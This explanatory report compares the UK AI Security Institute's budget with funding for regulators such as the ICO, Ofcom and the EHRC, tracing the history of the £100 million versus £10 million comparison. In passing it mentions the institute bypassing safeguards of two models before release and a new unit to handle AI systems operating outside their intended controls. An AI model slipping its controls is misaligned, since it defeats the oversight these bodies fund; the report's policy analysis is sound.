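# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with funding for existing regulators

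## Which bodies are being compared, and how is each paid for?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to compel or punish companies. The United Kingdom founded the first in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten more countries with something similar, including France and Japan. Over the same years, the British government left existing harms from AI, such as discrimination, privacy breaches, fraud and unsafe products, to regulators that mostly long predate the current wave of AI.

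British critics contrast the £100 million given to the forerunner of the UK's AI safety institute with the £10 million that regulators later got for AI skills. Similar comparisons are possible in the United States, Canada and the European Union. But safety institutes and regulators do different work and get their money from different sources under different rules, so a ratio between their budgets means little until those differences are clear.

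### The AI Security Institute and its counterparts

The British institute has had four names. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It became the AI Safety Institute that November, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Since February 2025 it has been the AI Security Institute, which has the same initials, AISI.

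The last change affected slightly more than the name. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, ministers promised tests for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. When the word "safety" was dropped from the name, the responsible department said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, although the minister, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would stay the same. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. AISI therefore has less of a stated interest in some of the harms that regulators handle than it had in 2023. Some overlap remains, since AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people.

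The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, researches how to make them safer and advises governments. It describes itself as a research organisation and has more than 100 technical staff. In a recent comparison on cyber tasks, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan described its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

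AISI cannot fine a company, make it hand over a model, or keep a product off the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute has been highly effective, point out that its access depends on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

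In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the testing and said that the government had advised British companies on the risks. AISI had no legal power to hold back the release, whatever Anthropic did with the findings.

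This may change. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A month later the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

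The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does have enforcement powers. It supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

### What existing regulators do about AI

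In March 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field, with no new AI regulator. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that Labour kept this arrangement after taking office but shifted the emphasis from enforcement towards promoting innovation. Ministers call the approach regulation "at the point of use", meaning that a regulator deals with AI when somebody uses it, for example to screen job applicants or read a scan.

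The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the whole economy, since almost every organisation handles personal data. Its remit covers AI, from the personal data in training sets to apps on phones. When it audited AI recruitment tools, it found that some let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics and others had scraped millions of profiles from job sites and social media. The companies accepted all of its roughly 300 recommendations. The ICO also deals with some of the same companies as AISI. For 2025-26, it planned to seek assurances from foundation model developers about the personal information in their training data.

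Ofcom regulates communications, including broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety. In November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check users' ages, and it has opened an investigation concerning the Grok chatbot on X. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that some chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within online safety law. In May a minister said the government had since taken a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots into scope (Westminster Brief). Ofcom has around 60 AI and machine-learning experts, so AISI does not have an overwhelming advantage in specialist staff, though Ofcom's experts cover much more than frontier models.

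The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) handles discrimination. It enforces the Equality Act against public and private employers and service providers, and has weaker powers under the Human Rights Act, which binds only public bodies. As an example of the problems that concern the EHRC, its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the same hearing that the tax authority had used AI to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not permanently left.

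The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) comes closest to checking AI before anyone can buy it. Software with a medical purpose very likely counts as a medical device, and a device must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 before it goes on sale. This is still far from licensing every product, because much medical software is in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer generally declares for itself that it meets the rules. The MHRA has proposed moving some of this software into higher classes.

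The ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti asked all three about this in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an uncorrected transcript. Stephenson said that the EHRC had no such power. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult it about high-risk processing but that it has "no veto as such". Breeze did not answer for Ofcom, but he had already said that its powers over AI apply to deployment and use, and online safety law puts duties on services without requiring Ofcom to license the AI behind them.

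AISI often sees a model before release but can only advise, while these three regulators can investigate and enforce but mostly act once a product is in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, considers the lack of any link between the two a failing in itself, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI's budget and the ICO's therefore pay for different work, and neither body has the power to stop a frontier model from launching.

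### Where the money comes from

AISI is a directorate of a government department and has no budget of its own in law. Ministers allot it a share of the department's Treasury funding. Until 2026 the department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which planned to give AISI £60 million a year up to 2029-30 (DSIT, 2025). In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transfers responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office.

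The EHRC depends on a government grant. It is a separate body with its own board, but a sponsoring department sets the grant each year. Stephenson told the Joint Committee that the grant had been £17.1 million since 2012 and that a small rise was expected for 2026-27. The EHRC competes with everything else the department funds, and has no other large source of income when prices rise.

Other regulators charge the organisations they oversee. A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that funds the regulator, while a fee is usually for a particular act, such as registering or applying for a licence, though the two overlap in practice. Organisations that handle personal data pay the ICO an annual fee that rises with their size, and a smaller government grant covers its freedom of information work. Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal operators, and the Online Safety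 Act extended charging to large online services. The MHRA receives fees from the makers of medicines and devices, as well as money from the health department. None of the existing charges is a levy on AI companies, though several proposals would add one.

Fee income is easy to miss in government accounts because departments generally show their budgets after subtracting the income they keep. The capital budget for 2026-27 in DSIT (2026) lists £0.5 million for the ICO. Elsewhere in the same document, DSIT puts the ICO's fee income at about £121 million and Ofcom's income at about £231 million. Anyone who compared AISI with the ICO using only the capital budget table would wrongly conclude that AISI has more money.

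The source of the money also affects who could have had it instead. Cutting the ICO's data protection work would save some money for the businesses that pay its fees, but would free up very little for a minister to spend on testing AI models. The EHRC's grant and AISI's allocation both come out of general taxation, so it makes more sense to think of a trade-off between them. The £10 million for regulators was earmarked, meaning that they could spend it only on a named purpose, and it came on top of their ordinary budgets, so it does not represent their total funding.

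### Day-to-day and capital spending

The Treasury divides departmental budgets into resource spending, which covers day-to-day costs such as pay, and capital spending, which covers investment. Salaries at a research institute usually count as capital, because HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) classifies research and development as capital, including the cost of the staff who conduct or manage it. Work qualifies as research and development if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and able to produce results that others could transfer or reproduce. DSIT followed this treatment in its 2026-27 plans, which list AISI in the research and development table alongside the Met Office and the UK Space Agency.

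AISI's place in that table is slightly less obvious than the Met Office's. The Treasury counts work on new testing methods as research but excludes laboratories whose main purpose is to test products and check that they meet standards. AISI fits the first description better, since the methods for testing frontier models are still being developed. If Parliament turned it into a licensing body, though, a good part of its spending would probably have to move to the resource side. Most of a regulator's work is already funded from that side, because handling complaints, investigating companies and going to court do not add to the stock of knowledge in the Treasury's sense.

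Departments may move money from resource to capital, with some exceptions, but not from capital to resource, because the Treasury wants firm control over current spending. A department could trim a regulator's day-to-day grant to help pay for a research institute, but it could not take £5 million from the institute to hire caseworkers unless the Treasury agreed to waive the rule. The Treasury treats such a request like a call on the Reserve, its contingency fund. DSIT's resource budget for 2026-27, for example, includes £21.5 million moved from capital for cloud computing.

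This weakens the simplest complaint about AISI, that ministers could have given its money to regulators instead, because they mostly couldn't once the budgets were set. It is much less of an answer to critics who object to the earlier decision, made at a spending review, about how much to put in each budget.

### New money, displacement and opportunity cost

The statement that an institute got money and regulators did not tends to combine three different complaints. They are easier to separate using a hypothetical department that has £100 million a year, gives £20 million of it to a product safety inspectorate, and decides to set up a testing institute that costs £10 million.

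If the Treasury raises the department's total to £110 million and the inspectorate keeps its £20 million, the institute runs on new money, meaning funds added to the department's total budget rather than moved within it. Suppose instead that the total stays at £100 million, the inspectorate's budget falls by £6 million to £14 million, and other programmes give up the remaining £4 million. This is displacement, which means that existing work has lost money, staff or attention because a new body received them.

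Opportunity cost is what the same money could have bought elsewhere, whether or not any other budget was cut. If an inspector costs £80,000 a year, £10 million could have paid for 125 inspectors for a year. A critic can therefore be right about the opportunity cost even if they are wrong that the spending displaced other funding.

The institute can be funded without new money and still displace no continuing work, if the department pays for it out of a programme that was ending anyway. Displacement can also happen without a budget cut. The inspectorate might keep all of its £20 million but lose its five best engineers to the institute, and that loss would not appear in any budget table.

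Reorganisations can also make budget comparisons misleading. When AISI's funding moves to the Cabinet Office, that department's budget should rise and the budget of AISI's former parent department should fall, but the transfer itself gives AISI no new money. The Treasury classes such a transfer as a change of classification and normally restates both departments' budgets.

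## Where did the comparison between £100 million and £10 million come from?

Ministers announced the £100 million in April 2023 and the £10 million in February 2024, and they never presented the two as alternatives. Most well-known critics from this period did not compare the two amounts either. They usually compared regulators' resources with the work regulators had to do or with the wealth of AI companies. Anyone can calculate the ten-to-one ratio from the government's announcements, but it is surprisingly hard to find in the statements where one would expect it.

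### The white paper and the taskforce

Ministers left AI to existing regulators in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on 29 March 2023, and gave them five principles to apply, including fairness, transparency and the ability to contest a decision. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2023) names the ICO, the EHRC, the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority among these regulators. Ministers also promised "central functions", teams of officials who would coordinate the regulators and watch for new risks. The principles had no legal force, so a regulator that was short of money could reasonably put its statutory duties first.

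Less than four weeks later, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on public service procurement, and the first public service pilots would start within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and modelled the taskforce on the Covid vaccines taskforce. Donelan said it would prioritise safety and reliability because the public and businesses needed to trust the technology before they would adopt it. The announcement does not mention testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

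The purpose changed over the following months. When ministers appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce in June, they said safety research would be a key focus in the run-up to an international summit. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the taskforce's change of name in September reflected its work on frontier risks, and when it became an institute in November, ministers left public-sector adoption and national capabilities to other parts of the department. By then the £100 million covered two financial years, 2023-24 and 2024-25.

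In April 2023, ministers decided to spend £100 million on a taskforce with several aims, mostly to do with industrial policy. Safety became its main aim over the next seven months, so it is a slight simplification to say that ministers originally committed the money to AI safety.

### Complaints in 2023

Sanchez-Graells (2023), a law professor at Bristol, made an early version of the comparison in *What's the rush*, written in June, the day after Hogarth's appointment. He wrote that most of the government's activity and investment was going into industrial policy and research projects rather than to "existing resource-strained regulators". His examples were the taskforce and a new £31 million academic centre on responsible AI. He accepted that such spending could be worthwhile, "but not at the expense of adequately resourcing regulators".

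This is close to the complaint people make now, although the £10 million did not exist yet. Sanchez-Graells was complaining about opportunity cost. He thought that regulators needed money and that ministers were spending it elsewhere, but he did not identify any regulator that had lost money to the taskforce. Much of his post is also about haste. He asked whether one pot of money could pay for both sovereign capabilities and safety research, and he was shocked that the new chair had invited expressions of interest in a £100 million project through a Google form.

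The following week the EHRC responded to the white paper. Its chair, Baroness Falkner, said that the regulator had to scale up to deal with AI and that "we cannot do that without government funding", according to Wired-Gov's *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023). She asked for money for a range of regulators, including the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

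Falkner was comparing the EHRC's budget with its duties. She did not mention the taskforce, and she welcomed the government's focus on safe AI. The only hint of rivalry is in the notes for journalists, where the EHRC cited a remark by Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, that discrimination was a more pressing worry than human extinction. That remark is about which risks matter most, and people can agree with it without having any opinion on the taskforce's budget.

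The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, discusses funding in more detail. It welcomes the "significant Government resource and attention" going to AI safety, but asks for a definition of safety wide enough to include everyday harms. It also recommends a dramatic increase in funding for regulators, and says the remits of the ICO and the EHRC were already too broad for their resources. Its benchmark is safety regulation in civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, where annual regulatory funding runs to tens of millions of pounds or more.

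This benchmark is useful because it compares regulators with regulators, but the comparison is loose. A nuclear regulator inspects a few very dangerous sites, whereas much of the work on AI consists of extra cases for bodies that already have staff, offices and legal powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a general-purpose technology would need spending on a similar scale whether one regulator did the work or many shared it. If that is right, £10 million split among many regulators was too little, whatever the taskforce received.

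The broadest protest came on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, when more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and several international trade union confederations, called the summit "a closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that millions of people were already feeling the harms of AI, such as being fired by an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

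The letter is a poor source for the budget comparison. The full text, which the TUC published as one of the three organisers, does not mention the taskforce's money or use the word "regulator". The signatories wanted to be included in the discussions and wanted attention paid to present harms. Their complaint is relevant to whether attention was displaced, but they alleged this about only one event, and the allegation did not depend on the taskforce's budget.

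### Ministers' replies and the Lords committee

Donelan gave the government's main defence to MPs on 13 December 2023, when Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether to expect an AI bill (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She said no, and that Britain was instead "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". She repeated the claim later in the hearing but gave no figures for other countries either time. She was explaining why the government did not need to legislate yet, so the claim was not really an answer to regulators who wanted more money. If anything, critics could have quoted it in support of their case.

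Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked Donelan directly whether regulators would get additional support, given that AI was bound to increase their workload. She said yes, and pointed to regular conversations with them, the new central function in her department, and £2 million that the government had recently given the DRCF. That was the only sum she named in her answers about regulators. Nobody compared it that day with the taskforce's £100 million, which was fifty times as large.

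Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told the same hearing that regulators typically already had the legal powers they needed, because British regulation mostly concerns outcomes, and that the remaining work was more about guidance. Data protection law already requires fairness, for example, so the ICO's task was to explain how to comply when AI is involved. Her point about powers is reasonable, but it does less to settle the question of money, because a regulator needs staff to write guidance and check whether anybody follows it.

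The Lords committee published its findings on 2 February 2024, before the government had announced any larger sum for regulators. Its best-known criticism is that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Much of what the peers wanted was commercial, rather than funding for regulators. They asked for more computing power, better skills, support for university spin-outs, and a study of whether Britain should have its own large language model. They also wanted faster action on near-term risks such as cyber attacks, disinformation and discrimination, and they thought worries about existential risk were exaggerated.

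The committee proposed giving the AI Safety Institute more to do and did not suggest taking anything from it. The new work would include methods for detecting societal harms and a leading role in designing compulsory tests for high-risk models. The committee also wanted ethicists and social scientists to advise the institute alongside the security experts.

The peers dealt with regulators in a separate chapter, after writing to ten of them about their staff. The Bank of England had 82 data scientists, the Financial Conduct Authority more than 75, and Ofcom 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. The ICO had nine people on AI governance and many more on related issues. The MHRA had one and a half AI governance specialists and two data scientists, with plans to hire more. The EHRC had no data scientists or AI governance specialists, and although it wanted some, it had little money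 to hire them.

The committee concluded that relying on existing regulators would work only if they were "properly resourced and empowered". It thought that Ofcom and the ICO appeared relatively well resourced, that the MHRA had growing gaps, and that the EHRC could not afford to pursue legal remedies. The evidence for a shortage is therefore strong for the EHRC, fairly good for the MHRA, and weak for some of the largest regulators. A single figure for "regulators" does not show most of these differences. Staff numbers are also a rough guide, since the Bank's data scientists mostly worked on monetary policy or in its supervisory arm and may have had little time for AI.

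The committee's sharpest criticism about resources concerned the central functions, which had 23 staff. When regulators gave evidence in November 2023, eight months after the white paper, they did not seem to know what was happening with these functions. The peers said that the slowness "reflects prioritisation choices". Ministers had set up the institute over the same period, so this is probably the closest the peers came to saying that it had been put ahead of the central functions, though they did not draw the link themselves.

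The government's witnesses conceded some of this and disputed the rest. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, acknowledged that the tone of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk, and said he hoped to talk about both with equal emphasis. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work had stayed balanced, whatever had happened to the public rhetoric. The peers found some support for her view, such as a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, though that sum is very small next to the taskforce's funding. Hogarth said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the government should deal with it before turning to the opportunities.

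### The February 2024 package

The £10 million arrived on 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, as part of the government's response to the consultation on the white paper. Donelan (2024), in a written statement to Parliament, put the whole package at over £100 million and listed what was in it:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine new AI research hubs | £80 million |
| Regulators' AI capabilities | £10 million |
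| Partnership with the United States on responsible AI | £9 million |
| Arts and humanities research on responsible AI | £2 million |

These items add up to £101 million, of which regulators got about a tenth. Most of the rest went to the hubs, which were to work on uses of AI in areas such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* also mentions £19 million for 21 projects to speed up the use of trustworthy AI, but this money appears to be separate from the £101 million.

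Regulators could use their £10 million for research and practical tools, such as new technical ways to examine AI systems. The money was meant to build expertise, and the announcement does not include ordinary enforcement work, such as handling complaints or taking companies to court, among its uses. In return, ministers asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, including an account of their existing skills.

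There were now two sums of about £100 million in circulation, and it is easy to confuse them. One is the taskforce's money from April 2023, which by this time paid for the AI Safety Institute. The other is the February 2024 package, which went mainly to research hubs and included the £10 million for regulators. The package did not fund the institute: the government said that the new measures "sit alongside" the £100 million it had invested there. (A third, unrelated sum of similar size is the £101 million over five years that the National Audit Office expected i.AI, a government unit building AI tools for departments, to need.)

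The mistake is hard to spot because the ratio is ten to one in both versions, but they support different complaints. If regulators got £10 million while the institute got £100 million, a critic can say that ministers preferred testing frontier models to enforcing existing law. If regulators got £10 million out of a £100 million package, most of the rest went to university-style research in fields like chemistry, and the institute isn't involved. The government's announcement gave both the institute's £100 million and the regulators' £10 million, so anyone could have made the first comparison from it alone.

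The reaction in February was mixed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", as Andrews (2024) reported in *UK DSIT lays out innovation-focused AI strategy*. He thought that regulators had too little funding and power, and that the government was relying too much on voluntary commitments from companies like Google and Meta. He said ministers should not wait for a "Post Office-style scandal", referring to the hundreds of sub-postmasters wrongly prosecuted because of faulty accounting software.

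Birtwistle's phrase fits a contrast between the institute and regulators better than any other criticism from these months, because the institute was the government's most obvious new pair of eyes and regulators are the bodies with hands. But he was describing the government's whole approach, and his remedy was binding legislation. He did not ask for the institute's money to go to regulators, and his organisation had welcomed the taskforce's funding the previous summer.

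Others were more positive. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, said she particularly supported giving regulators further resources, which is some evidence that the companies were not lobbying to keep regulators underfunded. In *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities*, written for the Royal Statistical Society, Tarran (2024) reports that Donelan told the Lords committee on the day of the announcement that the government would "stay on top" of what regulators needed. Tarran expected regulators to welcome the money but left open whether it would answer the criticism that ministers had been too slow.

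In an update on its approach to AI, the EHRC said that it would need extra resources to take on the white paper's principles and that, "as yet, government has not provided any additional resources". Smulian reports in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* that the EHRC would take the principles into account in work it had already planned, on subjects such as AI in recruitment and police use of facial recognition. It had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the principles before its current strategy ended, because that would mean moving a significant amount of money from other commitments.

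This is the most concrete consequence of a shortage that any critic described. It also undercuts Munby's argument from December that regulators mostly needed to produce guidance, because the EHRC could not afford to produce it. The EHRC was again comparing its budget with its own duties, and it did not blame the institute.

### "Clearly insufficient"

The most quoted phrase about the £10 million, "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", comes from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. The MPs considered the sum particularly inadequate compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers.

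The committee reached this view partly by calculating what each regulator would receive. Ministers had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI. If those regulators shared the £10 million equally, each would get about £714,000, which the committee put at roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

The percentage does not show very much, because Microsoft's turnover comes from everything it sells, from office software to games consoles, and the company spends only a tiny part of it on dealing with British regulators. £714,000 is also a small addition for a body as large as Ofcom. A more useful measure is the number of staff it would pay for, which is about nine specialists for a year at £80,000 each. That would have transformed the EHRC, which had none, but made little difference to the Financial Conduct Authority.

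The comparison with developers makes more sense if it is about legal and technical disputes. A regulator that investigates a large AI company has to understand the company's systems and may have to face its lawyers in court. The committee was worried about regulators' capacity to do this, and noted that some would have to carry out resource-intensive investigations. The relevant figure would then be what companies spend on such disputes, which the committee did not estimate.

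Its other evidence was probably stronger, though less eye-catching. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the MPs that the Treasury had held Ofcom to "a flat cash budget cap" for many years. Ofcom had coped by becoming more efficient, but would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Since Ofcom's money comes mostly from industry, raising the cap would not have required ministers to take money from the AI Safety Institute.

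The committee also cited the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body. Some regulators had told that body that tight finances limited the speed and scale of their work on AI. A different Lords committee, on industry and regulators, had found that some regulators lacked the resources for their existing functions, while others had gained responsibilities without a matching increase in funding. Neither finding depends on how much other bodies received. The MPs recommended more funding, in consultation with the regulators, and suggested that the next government consider a levy on industry.

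The committee did not compare regulators with the institute. It praised the institute for quickly hiring experts from leading companies and universities, and told the next government to keep letting it recruit the people it needed. But it was concerned that the institute might not be getting the access to models before release that companies had agreed to at Bletchley Park. The committee thought both the institute and the regulators were too weak in relation to AI developers, because the institute lacked guaranteed access and the regulators lacked money.

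Clark made the same comparison when the report came out. LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reports his fear that British regulators had too little money "compared to the finance that major developers can command". Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* also describes "huge financial disparities between regulators and leading AI developers", and discusses the institute only in connection with access to models. The committee called the regulators' funding "clearly insufficient", but it was not judging the institute's share.

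The department replied to Clark that it was taking steps to regulate AI and was improving regulators' skills "as part of a wider £100 million funding package". This was accurate, but a listener who did not know how the February package was divided could easily have concluded that regulators were getting most of the £100 million, when about £90 million of it was for research.

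## How large is the UK gap once the figures are put on the same footing?

AISI's planned budget for 2026-27 is £60 million. That is about three and a half times the EHRC's whole grant, but only half of what the ICO collects in data protection fees and about a quarter of Ofcom's income. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to the relative size of these bodies. It may be more accurate for spending on AI alone, but regulators do not report that separately, so any estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

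### AISI's budget since 2023

| Financial year | AISI's money | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 and 2024-25 | £100 million in total | Initial commitment |
| 2025-26 | £66 million | Planned budget |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year (£240 million in total) | Planned budget |
| Period not stated | £120 million more | Announcement in October 2026 |

These figures are all commitments or plans rather than audited spending. The £100 million averages £50 million a year, but the taskforce started from nothing in 2023, so it probably spent less in its first year and more in its second. The spending summary in DSIT's (2026) annual report has no separate line for AISI, so it is hard to tell whether the institute spent its full £66 million for 2025-26.

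The cost of the Bletchley Park summit also complicates the comparison. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the department spent £27.7 million on the summit in 2023-24, nearly three times what ministers later gave regulators for AI skills. DSIT did not say whether any of this came from the taskforce's £100 million. If all of it did, the taskforce had about £72 million left for two years of other work. If none of it did, the government spent more on AI safety in those two years than the usual figure suggests.

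The £66 million first appeared in April 2025, when DSIT allocated a £13.9 billion research budget (DSIT, 2025). AISI received just under 0.5% of it, about half as much as the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards. AISI's allocation is large compared with the EHRC's budget but small compared with most of what DSIT funded.

The £240 million for the following four years came from the 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing AI and spreading its use. AISI's share is 12%, while up to £500 million, more than twice as much, is for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. A critic who thinks regulators are underfunded could cite that unit's funding at least as easily as AISI's.

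The plan for 2026-27 was £60 million, 9% below the £66 million for 2025-26, although DSIT described it as enough "to maintain current operations". DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide, because it might move money between years or programmes. The budget was then due to stay flat until 2029-30. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025-26. Until October 2026, AISI was therefore facing a milder version of the freeze that the EHRC complains about.

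The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not spend most of its money on technical salaries. It lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Dividing £66 million by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee, much more than even a very well-paid researcher costs. The rest presumably goes on things like computing power, the other teams and outside research.

AISI funds outside research through, for example, the Systemic Safety Grants Programme, which it runs with two public research funders. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the programme's total as £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase for around 20 projects, or about £200,000 each. The total is nearly as much as the £10 million ministers announced for all regulators.

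### The October 2026 increase

On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems, doing research, and developing technical standards.

The Treasury did not attach a period to the sum. It is probably a total for several years, because the Treasury wrote "per year" when it meant an annual amount, as it did for £10 million a year of research on how AI will change jobs. The word "additional" suggests that the money comes on top of the existing £240 million, for a total of £360 million. How much this adds to a single year depends on how long it has to last:

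| If the £120 million covers | AISI's yearly budget would be | Multiple of the EHRC's £17.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £180 million | 10.5 |
| Two years | £120 million | 7.0 |
| Three years (2027-28 to 2029-30) | £100 million | 5.8 |
| Four years (2026-27 to 2029-30) | £90 million | 5.3 |

Three years is only a guess, but it seems the most natural one, since AISI's existing plans end in 2029-30 and more than half of 2026-27 had already passed. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to a future spending review, which ministers could use to change the underlying £60 million.

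The increase is large compared with the budgets of the smaller regulators, whatever period it covers. The EHRC's budget is £17.1 million a year, so £120 million would fund the whole organisation for seven years.

AISI's budget is also becoming a less complete measure of what the government spends on the risks of advanced AI. *Budget 2026*, a City AM article (Koopman, 2026), reported £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, which is very close to AISI's own subject. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences.

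Together with AISI's £120 million, these come to £455 million, of which AISI gets about a quarter. Only part of this total is spending on AI safety. Much of it uses AI as a tool for defence, and some would be useful even without any threat from AI. Better disease surveillance, for example, also helps against natural outbreaks.

None of these five items funds existing regulators' work on present harms. The closest is scoping work for a cyber security regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Critics may find the jobs research a better comparison. Ministers have promised £10 million a year to study how AI affects employment, while in 2024 they promised a one-off £10 million to help regulators understand AI.

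### What the regulators have

Most regulators' total budgets are much larger than the £10 million, and they vary widely. Ofcom's £231 million, the ICO's £121 million in fees and the EHRC's £17.1 million come to about £369 million a year. Including the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the MHRA would raise the total.

Ofcom and the ICO get most of their income from fees and charges, so DSIT's accounts for 2025-26 record only £34 million of its own spending on Ofcom and £11 million on the ICO. The £45 million total is about two-thirds of the £66 million that AISI was due to cost the department that year, although AISI's total budget is much smaller than either regulator's.

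Both comparisons are legitimate. Total income better measures what a regulator can do, because money from telecoms companies pays for investigators just as Treasury money does. The department's spending better measures where ministers chose to put public money. The £45 million figure therefore better supports the criticism that ministers favour AISI than the claim that regulators are tiny.

The EHRC is behind on either measure. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that £17.1 million was already the minimum it needed for its statutory functions when the freeze began in 2012. The EHRC has since taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting. She described the effect of the freeze as "a 35% cut over the last 10 years".

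Stephenson's figure of 35% is plausible, although the period is slightly off. A fixed sum loses 35% of its value when prices rise by about 54%. Over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025, that requires average inflation of 3.4% a year, which is believable given how quickly prices rose in 2022 and 2023. Over ten years it would take 4.4% a year, so she probably meant the whole time since 2012. The exact loss depends on the price index used. She was also giving oral evidence that she had not yet had the chance to correct, and the EHRC's accounts may not show exactly £17.1 million every year.

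If her 35% is right, the grant would have to be about £26.3 million to buy what it bought in 2012, which leaves a shortfall of roughly £9.2 million a year. Undoing the freeze at this one small regulator would take nearly as much money every year as ministers set aside for all regulators in 2024. It would only restore the EHRC to what was considered the minimum in 2012, before it had to deal with chatbots or automated recruitment.

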